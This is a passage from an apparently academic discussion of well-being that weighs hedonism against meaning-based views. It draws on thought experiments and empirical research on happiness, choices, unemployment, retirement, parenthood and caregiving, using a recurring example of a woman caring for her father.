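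Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, in *AI Wellbeing*, call Lin's reply ad hoc. They argue that most philosophers don't tie desire or knowledge to consciousness, and that it looks suspicious to invent special kinds of each just to exclude zombies. That seems right about knowledge. But loving someone ordinarily includes being glad to see her and worrying when she is late, and few people would say that a being that had never felt anything could love in that way. So Mara's relationship with her father can require both that she have feelings and that he be her father. Lin's reply therefore doesn't look ad hoc when applied to the goods most important to the meaning view.

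Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini go further and reject the first premise, so they accept that a being without consciousness could have well-being. They ask us to picture a zombie with satisfied desires and real achievements, and then give it one permanent experience of a plain white visual field. If its achievements didn't benefit it before, adding the white field shouldn't change that, and neither should a permanent background of mild pleasure. They conclude that consciousness can't be a general requirement for well-being, and that whatever it contributes must come through particular goods.

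This is a good argument against the idea that any experience, however slight, is enough. It is less effective against Lin, who also thinks that consciousness contributes through particular goods. The white field is unrelated to the zombie's achievements, whereas Mara's worry about her father is part of her love for him.

They also argue that if your desires come true overnight, you might naturally say in the morning that your life got better while you were asleep. A defender of the first premise can reply that well-being requires only the *capacity* for consciousness. But then a being could have well-being throughout its life without ever having an experience, as long as it could have had one, and the premise loses most of its appeal.

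Someone could instead reject the second premise and say that well-being requires feeling, but that feeling isn't part of every good. Hawkins describes a thesis with a similar structure, the conditional value thesis, on which a fact about someone's life is good for her only if she knows about it. The white field is also awkward for someone who rejects the premise in this way, unless the feeling has to be related to the good somehow.

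The argument therefore does not refute *Meaning adds* if the goods of a role consist partly of feeling. But a defender of the meaning view must then give up the claim that a role adds value independently of how it feels. If Mara no longer felt any emotion, including affection, worry or relief, the defender would have to accept that much of the good of looking after her father had gone, even if she still did everything a daughter should.

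### How much weight these judgements can bear

A single well-made case can refute a claim that is supposed to hold without exception. If even one person knowingly turns down a more pleasant life for herself, for reasons unconnected with pleasure, then it isn't true that people want only pleasure. Refuting hedonism about well-being is harder, because a hedonist can admit that people want other things but deny that getting those things benefits them. The argument against hedonism therefore also has to assume that what people value on reflection is evidence of what is good for them. This assumption is reasonable, and nearly everyone who writes about well-being relies on it somewhere, but surveys about the experience machine can't test it.

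Some philosophers answer the experimental findings by saying that experts judge cases better than students do. Löhr (2018), in *The experience machine and the expertise defense*, starts from the finding that some people reject the machine for themselves but would advise a stranger to enter it permanently. He found philosophers only slightly more consistent than other people across different versions of the case, which gives this reply little support. Philosophers may also be biased because they have learned from textbooks that the right answer is to refuse.

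*On Second Thought*, by Kneer, Colaço and colleagues, describes how a series of experiments has challenged the use of such judgements in philosophy generally. Kauppinen's *Who's Afraid of Trolleys?* defends the practice in ethics, arguing that expertise with thought experiments involves more than quick verdicts on isolated stories. This defence has some merit. We learned little from the percentages in Nozick's original case alone, and more when Weijers changed one feature at a time and Rowland noticed that Boris's machine offered more pleasure as well as less reality. But comparing and correcting cases in this way is slow, and so far it has left careful philosophers on opposite sides about Vulcans and zombies.

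People's answers may also depend on when they are asked. In Weijers's first survey, people interested in virtual reality were more willing to plug in, and a generation that has grown up with convincing simulated worlds may find Nozick's tank less alarming than his first readers did. If most people came to accept the machine, most opponents of hedonism would still think that reality matters and would say that people had stopped recognizing this. But if they would discount majority opinion then, they can't rely heavily on the 84 per cent who refuse the machine now.

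These thought experiments are least helpful for judging how much of one good to give up for another. Most involve extremes, such as losing every real relationship or every feeling, whereas Mara has kept some of each. Someone could be certain that the machine would be bad for her and that becoming a zombie would be worse, and still not know how many broken nights she should accept to look after her father herself. Surveys about more ordinary choices involve trade-offs closer to Mara's.

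## Surveys of what people choose and what they call a good life

Economists and psychologists have asked thousands of people whether they would take a better-paid job with worse hours, or miss something enjoyable to keep a promise to be with a friend. Many people face choices like these, though few will ever be offered an experience machine. The surveys often ask which option would make people happier as well as which they would choose. When the two answers differ, someone is knowingly giving up some happiness for something else.

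### Choosing against one's own happiness

Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (*What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, 2012) surveyed 2,699 people: patients in a doctor's waiting room in Denver, a representative sample of American adults reached by telephone, and students at Cornell University. In one scenario, a job pays $80,000 a year and leaves time for seven and a half hours' sleep, while an otherwise identical job pays $140,000 but leaves time for only six. Most respondents said both which option they thought would make them happier and which they thought they would choose.

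The two answers agreed 83 per cent of the time. The disagreements usually went in the same direction, which suggests that most weren't slips. The table gives results for the Cornell students, leaving out those who expected no difference in happiness.

| Expected to be happier with | But chose | Share who did this | Share who did the reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interesting internship | Boring internship that helps them get a job | 35% | 3% |
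| More sleep | More pay | 23% | 1% |
| Sociable college in a big city | More selective college in an isolated town | 22% | 3% |
| Front-row seats at a concert | Close friend's birthday dinner | 15% | 7% |
| Special family gathering | Saving the $500 air fare | 12% | 5% |
| Free slice of apple | Free slice of orange | 3% | 2% |

The choice between an apple and an orange was a check on the method. Little except enjoyment is at stake in that choice, so the two answers should agree, and they almost always did.

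The birthday dinner seems to support the meaning view, since people give up a concert to be a good friend. But in all seven scenarios that involved money, people favoured the money more when choosing than when predicting their happiness, even when the alternative was living near friends or seeing their family. Nor did people favour duty more when choosing in a scenario Benjamin and colleagues gave to the Denver patients. You are driving to a concert when you see a truck hit a parked car and leave, and you are the only witness. Twelve per cent expected to be happier if they stopped to call the police but said they would drive on, while 7 per cent expected to be happier if they drove on but said they would stop.

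The students also compared the options on eleven other aspects of life, such as their family's happiness and their sense of purpose. Their own expected happiness accounted for 38 per cent of the variation in what they chose. The other eleven aspects together accounted for 21 per cent, and all twelve for 41 per cent, only three percentage points more than happiness alone. Of the eleven, purpose had the most weight, about a quarter that of happiness, followed by control over one's life, family happiness and social status.

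These figures probably understate how much purpose matters, so they support hedonism less than a hedonist may think. If a student chooses a job for its purpose and also expects that purpose to make her happier, this analysis counts much of the effect of purpose as an effect of happiness. The other aspects also counted for more in decisions that students regard as important, such as the choice between internships, which is closer to Mara's decision than the choice of a piece of fruit is. Adding these aspects to the analysis of the internship choice raised the explained variation from 24 to 37 per cent, and family happiness had nearly as much weight as the student's own.

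Weakness of will doesn't seem to explain the results. Benjamin and colleagues also asked many people which option they would *want* themselves to choose, and the study's main conclusions about the other aspects held when these answers were used. Only 7 per cent of the students said at least one choice they had made against their expected happiness was a mistake, although 23 per cent thought they would regret one.

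### What a little more of each thing is worth

In a 2014 follow-up, the same research group listed 136 aspects of life and asked about 4,600 Americans to choose between imagined futures that differed in a few of them. The overall well-being of oneself and one's family ranked first, followed by the family's happiness and then health. Being a good person who lives by one's own values ranked fourth, having a meaningful life tenth, being satisfied with life eleventh, and how much of the time one feels happy thirty-first. Some rankings varied widely between groups. For example, a sense of purpose ranked ninth among people who went to religious services at least monthly and seventy-second among everyone else.

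The main analysis in *What Do People Want?* (Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) covers 896 Americans, who rated their own lives on 126 aspects from 0 to 100 and then chose between small changes from those ratings, such as a few more points for their family's happiness or for having their traditions honoured. The researchers used more than half a million choices to estimate how much people valued one more point of each aspect. For parents, a point of their children's health was worth about 67 times as much as a point of the average aspect. A point of feeling happy or being satisfied with life was worth only about twice the average, or a little less. In a revised summary, Benjamin and colleagues conclude that these people value family, money and health most.

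If we take the estimates at face value, people care far more about how their children are doing than about their own feelings. But the method requires people to imagine one thing changing while everything else stays the same, and few parents can picture a sick child getting better without also picturing their own relief. The estimated value of the child's health may therefore include the value parents place on not being frightened.

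Even a parent who managed to leave out her own feelings might not be telling us about her well-being. The researchers asked about preferences, and they say in a footnote that they generally expect preference, value and well-being to differ little in their surveys. But those differences matter more than anything else in the dispute about Mara. Most parents would accept a worse life for themselves to make a child well, and would call it a sacrifice. The figure of 67 may measure how much parents love their children without showing how much a healthy child adds to the parent's own good.

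The estimates also give little support to the idea that people value filling a role for its own sake. "You doing your duty" came 103rd out of 126, and aspects of work did worse than the researchers expected. People seem to care more about the particular people their roles connect them to. This fits a meaning view on which Mara's good as a caregiver depends on her father's good, but not one on which being a dutiful daughter is valuable whatever happens to him.

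### Choosing between whole lives

Adler, Dolan and Kavetsos (2017), in *Would you choose to be happy?*, asked people to choose between a happy life that lacked something else and an unhappy life that had it. Around 6,500 people took part in Britain, and a similar number in the United States. One pair offered a life in which you are satisfied but don't have enough money to get by, and a life in which you have enough money but aren't satisfied. Other pairs set happiness against health, having children, a career or education. Depending on the pair, happiness meant a good daily mood, satisfaction with life or a sense that one's activities are worthwhile.

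On average, people preferred every kind of happiness to everything except health, which about three in five chose over happiness. Happiness appealed to them most when it meant a good mood and least when it meant worthwhile activities. This is some of the better survey evidence for the experience view, though nobody in the study chose directly between feeling good and doing something worthwhile. Participants also said which life was *better*, and those answers differed little from their choices, according to *Would you choose to be happy?*, Paul Dolan's summary in LSE Business Review. Dolan is inclined to think that people ought not to care about things that don't contribute to their happiness, but he says his co-authors disagree.

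It is odd that health beat happiness, because a main reason to want health is that illness is miserable. Only about 15 per cent of people found each scenario hard to believe, so disbelief probably isn't the explanation. *Better the devil you know* (Adler, Dolan and colleagues, 2021), a later study of 4,000 people, found that happier people more often chose the happy life and healthier people the healthy one. They may have been sticking with what they knew, like some of those who refuse the experience machine, or they may have become happy or healthy partly because they cared about it. We can't tell which from the choices alone.

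Most of Adler's participants would rather be happy than have children, whereas the parents in the 2025 study put their children's health above everything else. These results are compatible, because someone deciding whether to become a parent has no particular child to care about yet. Defenders of the meaning view can say that becoming parents gave these people a new good, while a hedonist can say that it made them liable to suffer if their children fell ill.

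For *Happiness, Meaning, and Psychological Richness* (2020), Shigehiro Oishi and colleagues asked people in nine countries whether they would ideally want a happy life, a meaningful one or a psychologically rich one. A psychologically rich life is full of varied and interesting experiences that change how a person sees the world. The happy life was the most popular choice, picked by roughly 50 to 70 per cent of people depending on the country. About 14 to 39 per cent chose the meaningful life, and 7 to 17 per cent chose the rich one.

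People who choose a rich life over a happy one may still hold the experience view, since they might agree with van der Deijl that the novelty of an experience is good in itself. Those who choose a meaningful life over a happy one are a bigger problem for hedonism, if by "meaningful" they mean more than a feeling of fulfilment. They were a sizeable minority in most of the countries. But a forced choice shows only what each person ranks first, and someone who picks happiness may care almost as much about meaning.

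### How much happiness, and whose

Kuba Krys and colleagues argue in *Happiness Maximization Is a WEIRD Way of Living* (2024) that maximising happiness is an ideal typical of Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies, and much less common elsewhere. If happiness were the only thing that mattered, we might expect people to want as much of it as possible. Krys and colleagues suggest the ideal may have developed in north-western Europe because a mild climate made survival there comparatively easy, but this is hard to test.

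A hedonist can explain some of this variation. In places where people think great happiness attracts envy or is followed by misfortune, someone who wants only moderate happiness may be trying to avoid misery later. But if people would still prefer moderate happiness even if having more had no bad consequences, they must be aiming at something else, such as harmony with those around them.

Krys and others also found that people value their family's well-being more than their own (*Family Well-Being Is Valued More Than Personal Well-Being*, 2021). The study covered only four countries, but the American surveys agree with it. This doesn't show that people reject the experience view, because someone who thinks only feelings make a life good could still care more about her family's feelings than her own. Mara may value her father's comfort more than hers without believing that his comfort is part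 of her good.

### What people mean by "happy" and "meaningful"

When people say they want to be happy, they may not mean only that they want to feel good. In an early experiment, Jonathan Phillips, Luke Misenheimer and Joshua Knobe described a woman called Maria who usually feels excited and enjoys what she is doing. Some people read that she is a devoted mother whose children adore her, and others that she is chasing the life of a celebrity in Los Angeles. People were more willing to call the mother happy, although Maria felt equally good in both descriptions. When Maria felt bad, her way of life made little difference to whether people called her unhappy.

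In *True Happiness* (2017), Phillips and colleagues found that people are less inclined to call someone happy if he lives an immoral life, even if he feels good and is satisfied with his life. Academics, including some who study happiness, showed the same pattern. The researchers concluded that the ordinary concept of happiness is partly moral, and that people weren't simply assuming that the immoral person felt worse than described.

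Michael Prinzing and Barbara Fredrickson dispute that last point in *No Peace for the Wicked?* (2023). In their experiments, people thought that immoral characters had fewer good feelings, apparently because they expected such characters to be at odds with themselves. This belief about the characters' feelings largely explained why people called them less happy. If that is right, people just find it hard to believe that an immoral person is content, and the ordinary concept of happiness may be closer to the hedonist's than Phillips thought.

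Hedonism is a claim about what makes a life good, so it doesn't depend on how people use the word "happy". But the dispute affects how we read the surveys. If Phillips is right, some of those who told Oishi that they wanted a happy life meant a good life in a broader sense, so not all of their answers support hedonism. Some of the people Benjamin surveyed may also have expected to be "happier" at their friend's dinner partly because they thought it was right to be there.

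Prinzing, De Freitas and Fredrickson ran similar experiments on meaning, reported in *The Ordinary Concept of a Meaningful Life* (2022). Participants thought a life was more meaningful if the person found it fulfilling and, separately, if it did some good. Fulfilment counted even when the activity was pointless, such as copying out the dictionary by hand. So people are less demanding than Wolf, who requires both fulfilment and worth, and they would presumably see some meaning in the life of a Sisyphus who loved his stone. But participants didn't think that people who did bad things had meaningful lives, however fulfilled they felt.

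People can call a life meaningful without calling it good for the person living it. Someone could agree that copying out the dictionary gave a man's life some meaning but think he would have been better off doing something else.

### Whether people choose what is good for them

Suppose a student expects the interesting internship to make her happier, but chooses the boring one and insists that she hasn't made a mistake. If well-being consists in getting what we want, her choice is close to direct evidence that the boring internship is better for her. The same is true on Tiberius's theory, provided that a successful career is among the values that suit her. On both views, valuing something helps make it good, so when we ask people what they value, we learn about part of what makes their lives good. Their answers are weaker evidence if, as Wolf and Raz think, people can be wrong about what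 is worth having.

But defenders of the meaning view can't count only the choices that support it. If skipping a concert for a friend's birthday is evidence that friendship is good in itself, then giving up sleep for another $60,000 a year looks like evidence that money is too. They could reply that people want money to support their families. That is probably true of some, but the scenario doesn't specify what the money is for.

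On the experience view, people's choices are evidence about what is good for them only if people are good at choosing pleasant lives, which hedonists have reasons to doubt. Perez-Truglia and Macedo Rubião (2026), in *Is Money Overrated?*, found that Americans expected a 20 per cent rise in income to increase their satisfaction with life by 6.8 points out of 100, whereas the typical effect in the research they were later shown was about one point. People who saw this research lowered their expectations and became slightly less willing to take a job with 20 per cent more pay and 20 per cent more hours. So mistaken forecasts, at least of satisfaction with life, influence what people choose.

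But such mistakes don't explain why people choose against their own forecasts. If a student takes the better-paid job even though she thinks more sleep would make her happier, it can't be because she overestimates how happy the money will make her. Mistaken forecasts are more relevant to the 83 per cent of cases in which people choose what they expect to make them happier.

The hedonist needs another explanation for the rest, such as habit. Christopher Hsee and colleagues have proposed "lay rationalism", the idea that people give too little weight to how they will feel and too much to reasons that seem sensible, such as a higher salary. This fits the choices that favour money, but skipping a concert for a friend's birthday doesn't look like the same mistake. A hedonist can also deny, as with the experience machine, that people benefit from getting what they want.

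Survey respondents usually choose the option they expect to make them happier. This fits both views, because defenders of the meaning view also expect a worthwhile role to bring good feelings.

A person's choice can also be misleading about what is best for them, because having to make the decision can affect what they choose. *Welfare and the Act of Choosing* gives the example of Norma, who would like to receive all of a sum of money but splits it equally when the decision is hers, because she would feel responsible for an unequal division. It would be wrong to conclude that an equal split is best for her. Mara might likewise choose to look after her father because she couldn't bear to decide against it. If her brother had arranged good care without asking her, she might have preferred that outcome.

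### Imagined choices and the wording of questions

The choices in Benjamin's surveys were hypothetical, so people may have described what they would like to think they'd do. Perez-Truglia and Macedo Rubião tested whether stated preferences match real choices by having an AI interviewer ask people about a decision they were facing, such as whether to move to another city for better pay. About a month later, 71.5 per cent of those who answered a follow-up survey had made their decision, and 74.3 per cent of these had chosen the option they originally preferred. Stated preferences are therefore a fair but imperfect guide to what people do.

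Imagined choices also have some advantages. Benjamin and colleagues point out that temptation, social pressure or bargaining within a family can push a real choice away from what someone prefers. A daughter whose relatives expect her to give up her job might do so, but say in a survey that she would rather keep it.

People may also answer in ways that make them look good. The 2025 study found that people put little value on earning more than those around them, but they may have been reluctant to admit wanting it. The researchers therefore asked some participants whether a person would play down wanting each aspect because it might make them look bad. The answers accounted for about 15 per cent of the variation in the logarithmic estimates, and correcting for them left the overall ranking much the same. That is reassuring, although people might also be reluctant to admit which wishes are embarrassing.

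The results are sensitive to small changes in the questions. In the 2012 study, aspects nearer the top of the list appeared more important, and people's own happiness mattered less as one of twelve items than when it had its own question. Answers about happiness and choice also differed less when separate groups answered the two questions than when the same people answered both. The average gap in the share favouring each option was 7.4 percentage points rather than 10.8, so asking both questions may prompt some people to look for a contrast.

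People also interpret the standard questions differently. In *What Do Happiness Data Mean?*, Benjamin, Debnam Guzman and colleagues (2021) asked people what they had in mind while rating their happiness or life satisfaction. The answers varied with the question and the person's background, and often differed from what researchers had assumed about the period people were considering and whether they were thinking of anyone besides themselves. For example, one mother might count her children's troubles when she rates her own life, while another might not.

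The choice of question can change which countries seem to be doing well. Krys and colleagues (2021) studied 13,009 people in fifty countries and found the usual pattern that people in more individualistic countries are more satisfied with their own lives. The pattern mostly disappeared with measures that put more emphasis on family and getting along with others.

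## Records of daily feeling and life evaluation when roles change

In surveys of stated choices, people imagine a different life. Researchers can also study people whose lives have changed, and record how they feel during an ordinary day and how they judge their life as a whole. If people who lose a role judge their lives to be worse but feel much as they did before, the two views imply different answers about how much they have lost.

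### Two ways to record a day, and one way to judge a life

In experience sampling, a phone or handheld computer prompts people at unpredictable moments to report what they are doing and how they feel. The study *Daily time-use compositions of physical behaviours* used a smartphone app alongside questions from New Zealand's official surveys, and sent each participant 21 prompts over a week. The method hardly relies on memory, but it is expensive and interrupts people, who may be least likely to answer at the worst moments of the day.

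Daniel Kahneman and colleagues introduced the day reconstruction method in 2004 to avoid these problems. People divide the previous day into episodes, such as breakfast or the drive to work. For each episode, they report how long it lasted, who they were with and how strongly they felt several emotions. The results resemble those from experience sampling and cover the whole day.

A life evaluation is a person's overall judgement of their life. In some surveys, people rate their satisfaction with life from 0 to 10. In others, they place themselves on the Cantril ladder, which runs from the worst possible life for them at the bottom to the best at the top. According to *Affect and satisfaction time dependency*, people judging the past half hour recall particular events, but people judging a whole year also rely on general beliefs about themselves. Mara's judgement of her year might depend as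 much on seeing herself as a good daughter as on any particular afternoon.

### Adding up moments

In a 1999 essay, Kahneman defined "objective happiness" as momentary feeling summed over time. Each moment's rating is subjective, but a fixed rule combines the ratings, so the person's later opinion of the period doesn't count. This is essentially Bentham's measure, and it gives the area under the curve we drew for Mara. It could also serve as a training target for a machine.

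People don't remember an experience by adding up its moments. Suppose Mara rates two difficult afternoons hour by hour, with 0 as neutral. On Tuesday, a neighbour takes over after three hours, and Mara feels neutral for the rest of the afternoon. On Thursday, the first three hours are just as bad, and the next two are milder but still unpleasant.

| | Tuesday | Thursday |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly ratings | −1, −2, −6 | −1, −2, −6, −3, −1 |
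| Sum | −9 | −13 |
| Average of the worst and last unpleasant hours | −6 | −3.5 |

Thursday contains everything that was bad about Tuesday and more. But if Mara's memory follows the peak-end rule, meaning it depends mainly on the most intense moment and the last one, she will remember Thursday as the better afternoon. Her memory will also show duration neglect, since the two extra hours in themselves will barely affect it.

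In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (1993), Kahneman, Barbara Fredrickson and colleagues had students hold one hand in painfully cold water for 60 seconds. In another trial, the students did the same and then kept the hand in for 30 more seconds while the water became slightly less cold. When they had to repeat one of the trials, 69 per cent chose the longer one. In 1996, Donald Redelmeier and Kahneman similarly found that patients' memories of pain during a colonoscopy had little to do with how long the procedure lasted.

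The peak-end rule may not hold for longer stretches of life. When Simon Kemp and colleagues (2008) compared students' happiness during a holiday with their later memories of it, the rule did not predict the memories especially well. Happiness on the most memorable or unusual day predicted them better. Mara's memory of a year of caring might therefore depend on how happy she was on one memorable or unusual day.

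A hedonist would call these errors and say Thursday was worse whatever Mara remembers. But summing the ratings assumes that a rating of −6 is three times as bad as a rating of −2, and that the value of an hour doesn't depend on the hours around it. Someone who thinks a life has the unity of a story will reject the second assumption. Kahneman later gave up the idea that well-being is only summed feeling. In *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), he wrote that an account of well-being can't ignore either what people want or how they feel as they live.

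### People who are out of work

Unemployment is a useful test because it removes both a role that many people value and an activity that few enjoy. Knabe, Rätzel and colleagues (2009), in *Dissatisfied with Life, but Having a Good Day*, interviewed 366 full-time employees and 348 long-term unemployed people in Berlin and Magdeburg. The interviewees reconstructed the previous day and rated four pleasant and four unpleasant feelings in each episode from 0 to 10. The researchers then calculated net affect, the average pleasant rating minus the average unpleasant one, and weighted each episode by its length.

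| | Employed | Unemployed |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with life (0 to 10) | 7.1 | 4.6 |
| Net affect over the day | 4.23 | 4.24 |
| Share of waking time when the strongest feeling was unpleasant | 15% | 17% |

The gap in life satisfaction was very large for this kind of research. Differences in income, health and other circumstances accounted for about half of it, leaving 1.25 points. The gap in daily feeling was close to zero.

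Two opposite effects produced that zero. The unemployed felt worse than the employed during almost every activity they had in common, including meals and watching television. If employees had kept their usual timetable but, outside work, felt as the unemployed did, their net affect would have fallen by 0.45 points. But work had the lowest net affect of anything employees did, and the unemployed spent that time on other things. They spent nearly twice as much time seeing people, which both groups enjoyed. The difference in how the two groups spent their time favoured the unemployed by 0.46 points. On Sundays, when most employees were free too, the employed scored 5.58 and the unemployed 4.68.

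Losing a job may well hurt in a way that hedonists count. An unemployed man who enjoys his dinner less than he used to has lost some pleasure, even if a free morning makes up for it. Knabe and colleagues suggest that people get used to unemployment in their daily lives but still regard a job as part of a good life, so they continue to rate their own lives low.

The study compared different people at a single time, so it can't show how unemployment affected them. Only about 15 per cent of the unemployed people approached took part, and the most despondent may have refused. The list of unpleasant feelings also left out sadness, which matters because Hoang and Knabe (2021), in *Replication*, found in American survey data that the unemployed were sadder and in more pain than the employed, though no worse on any other emotion measured. They re-examined two earlier studies that had drawn different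 conclusions from the same survey, and traced the disagreement largely to who counted as unemployed and which feelings the researchers measured. People who had lost a job against their will felt worse than those who had left one or were just entering the labour market.

*The Measure Matters* (Dolan, Kudrna and Stone, 2016) used diaries from 21,736 Americans. Unemployed people placed themselves about three quarters of a step lower on the life-evaluation ladder than employed people did, but the two groups didn't differ reliably in happiness or unpleasant feelings during the day. Each person rated at most three activities, which makes differences harder to detect.

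European data show broadly the same pattern. In the UK Time-Use Survey of 2014–15, unemployed people were 1.4 points less satisfied with life than employed people but enjoyed their days slightly more. However, only 123 unemployed people rated their enjoyment. In a German panel from 2012 to 2015, the unemployed found 94 per cent of their waking time pleasant, compared with 91 per cent for the employed. Very few members of that panel lost or found a job, so it can't establish whether a person's days improve when she stops working.

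### Retiring from unemployment

A change of role usually changes what someone does all day, but a person who has been unemployed for years can retire without doing anything differently. Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb (2011) used this as a natural experiment in *Changing Identity*. They drew on identity utility, a concept from the economists George Akerlof and Rachel Kranton for the satisfaction people get from living up to the norms of their social category. People of working age are supposed to have a job, but pensioners aren't. The long-term unemployed should therefore become more satisfied with life when they retire, while people who retire from a job should stay about as satisfied as before.

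German survey data from 1984 to 2009 fitted the prediction. Among 696 people who had been unemployed for at least two years, average life satisfaction rose from 6.12 to 6.47 on a scale from 0 to 10 when they retired. About 43 per cent became more satisfied and 27 per cent less. The average for the roughly 2,100 people who retired from a job stayed at about 7.2. After adjusting for changes in health, income and other circumstances, the researchers found that unemployed men with no earlier long spell of unemployment gained about 0.4 points more from retiring than similar men who retired from a job. Women with the same history gained almost nothing extra. In a later summary, Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb read the difference between the sexes as support for their theory, presumably because the expectation to have a job is stronger for men. But women who had been unemployed earlier did benefit from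 retiring, and the theory doesn't obviously explain why.

People who expected to enjoy retirement might have chosen to retire sooner. German rules reduce this concern because many unemployed people on means-tested benefits had to retire as soon as they qualified for a pension. The gain was even larger among people who had no control over the timing.

Other things may have changed too. Retirement also ends job-hunting, the least pleasant activity in the day for the unemployed people Knabe and colleagues interviewed. Hetschko and colleagues adjusted for whether people had been looking for work, but not for the worry of depending on benefits that an official might cut. More importantly, the survey asked how satisfied people were but did not record what they did and felt each day. A new pensioner might enjoy his breakfast more because nobody will ask him whether he has found a job yet. To rule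 this out, researchers would have to reconstruct the same people's days before and after they retire.

Hetschko and colleagues add that hope keeps the unemployed unhappy, because people who might still find a job keep comparing themselves with those who have one. In *Examining interindividual differences in unemployment-related changes in subjective well-being*, Lawes, Hetschko and colleagues (2025) found that unemployment lowered life satisfaction particularly among people who thought they had little chance of another job, which is hard to reconcile with that claim. Perhaps hope helps in the first months and hurts after several years, but neither study tests that.

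Suppose better data confirmed that a man's days feel the same before and after he retires and that only his judgement of his life improves. The experience view would imply that he is no better off and has merely stopped judging his life so harshly. On some versions of the meaning view, he is better off because he no longer fails in a role that matters to him. We could not use the data to decide which view is right. Dolan and colleagues likewise think their own figures "can never resolve the normative debate" over which measure of well-being to use.

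The retirement result also doesn't fit every meaning view. Only other people's expectations of the man, and perhaps his own, have changed. He hasn't taken up a worthwhile project or become good at anything, so Wolf's account, which requires active engagement with something worthwhile, gives no reason to think his life has become more meaningful. The finding best fits the idea that it is good for people to meet the norms of their category, whatever those norms are. That idea would also apply to Hill's deferential wife, who met the norms of her category perfectly.

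### Children and other people who need care

Parents often say that their children are the best thing in their lives. In the study that introduced the day reconstruction method, Kahneman and colleagues asked 909 working women in Texas about their previous day. Looking after children ranked twelfth of sixteen activities for pleasant feeling, below cooking and watching television and just above using a computer. Newspapers gave this result a lot of attention. But the ranking covered only episodes that the women described as childcare, so it presumably left out many pleasant hours when a child just happened to be there. When the researchers grouped episodes by who the women were with, time with children was almost as pleasant as time with a husband or partner.

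In *Accounting for the Richness of Daily Activities* (2009), Mathew White and Paul Dolan asked people to report how rewarding they had found each episode of their day, as well as how pleasurable. Time with children and work both ranked higher for reward than for pleasure, while television ranked higher for pleasure.

S. Katherine Nelson and colleagues challenged the gloomy picture of parenthood in *In Defense of Parenthood* (2013). In their data, parents reported more good feeling and more meaning during the day than people without children, and more of both while looking after their children than at other times. Saurabh Bhargava, Karim Kassam and George Loewenstein objected that parents differ from other people in ways that could explain the first comparison, such as being more likely to be married. The second comparison avoids that problem because it compares the same parents at different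 times. But it can't show whether having children made them happier overall, since tiredness from raising children may make the rest of their day worse.

Angus Deaton and Arthur Stone (2014) found in a very large American survey that people with children at home had both more joy and more stress in their daily lives. This may be why the earlier studies disagreed, since parents will seem to do badly if a researcher asks about many negative feelings and few positive ones.

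In the German interviews by Knabe and colleagues, childcare was the only activity that unemployed people found more satisfying than employed people did, at 7.85 against 7.14 out of 10. The unemployed may have been less hurried, or being a father may have mattered more to men who had lost their other main role. The study didn't measure the second possibility.

There is less evidence of this kind about caring for adults. Michael Poulin and colleagues (2010) used experience sampling with people looking after an ill spouse. The carers tended to feel better when they had spent more time actively helping, especially if they saw themselves and their partner as depending on each other. Being on call had no such benefit. For Mara, this suggests that an hour spent helping her father wash may feel better than an hour listening for him from the next room, and that how she sees their relationship affects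 how the help feels. In the retirement data, women became less satisfied with life when someone in the household began to need care, while men didn't. The survey doesn't explain the difference, but it probably has something to do with who did the caring.

### Whether purpose is a feeling

Defenders of the meaning view might cite White and Dolan's results as support, because the participants seem to have found something besides pleasure in time with children. Dolan, however, argues in *Happiness by Design* (2014) that happiness consists of experiences of pleasure *and* purpose over time. On his view, purpose is something we feel while helping a child with homework or finishing a piece of work, and an hour can be good because it feels purposeful even if it isn't much fun.

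If Dolan is right, much of the evidence in favour of roles supports experience instead. Mara's long afternoons might score badly for pleasure but well for purpose. To say whether she is better off, Dolan would need to know how much purpose makes up for a given amount of misery, which reports of daily life can't show. But Mara's total already includes any feeling of purpose, so his proposal doesn't raise it.

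The American diaries allow a partial test. Dolan and colleagues found that activities people rated as more meaningful also tended to be happier, but variation in meaning accounted for only 16 per cent of the variation in happiness and about 1 per cent of the variation in unpleasant feeling. So people weren't simply using "meaningful" to mean "pleasant". However, they reported how happy they *felt* and how meaningful they *considered* what they were doing. Someone could judge an activity meaningful by thinking about it, without attending to any feeling. These answers are therefore weak evidence that purpose is felt, which Dolan's theory requires.

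The findings on unemployment are also a problem for the proposal. Unemployed people rated their activities as no less meaningful than employed people did, yet they placed themselves lower on the ladder. If the ratings capture felt purpose, a loss of it can't explain why unemployed people think their lives are worse. Dolan could answer that people judge their lives by what society expects of them, and that these judgements aren't what matters. That position is consistent, but it means setting aside what the unemployed say about their own lives, and many of them would object.

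The link between purpose and pleasure also varies from person to person. In the German panel, about 30 per cent of workers said their work had no deeper meaning, and they were more likely to find their work pleasant than people who saw a little meaning in it. Some people may not look to their jobs for meaning.

### What goes with happiness and what with meaning

Roy Baumeister, Kathleen Vohs and colleagues compared happiness and meaning in *Some Key Differences Between a Happy Life and a Meaningful Life* (2013). They surveyed 397 adults over about a month and let each person decide what "happy" and "meaningful" meant. The two ratings were fairly closely correlated, so the researchers looked for factors that predicted each one after controlling for the other.

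People whose needs and wants were satisfied tended to be happier, but this had little to do with how meaningful they found their lives. People who described themselves as givers found their lives more meaningful, while takers were happier. Worry, stress, and thinking a lot about the past and the future were all associated with more meaning and less happiness. Expressing one's identity mattered for meaning but hardly at all for happiness. Mara fits the pattern of more meaning and less happiness well, as would many parents of small children.

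People with more meaning in their lives were generally happier as well, so the findings don't imply that a meaningful life is usually an unhappy one. The contrasts concern what remains after removing the large overlap between meaning and happiness. The study also can't show that giving makes a life more meaningful, because someone who already thinks her life matters may have more energy for other people, or may like to think of herself as a giver.

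Using polls from 132 countries, Shigehiro Oishi and Ed Diener (2014) found that people in rich countries were more satisfied with their lives, but people in poor countries were more likely to say their lives had an important purpose or meaning. Religion accounted for much of the difference in meaning, since poorer countries tend to be more religious.

The Global Flourishing Study, led by Tyler VanderWeele and Byron Johnson, has newer and more detailed data. Its first results, published in 2025, cover more than 200,000 people in 22 countries, and its questions include how worthwhile people find their activities and whether they understand their purpose in life. Indonesia scored highest and Japan lowest on an overall measure that combines happiness with health, meaning, character and relationships. Several rich countries did fairly well on life evaluation and financial security but less well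 on meaning and relationships.

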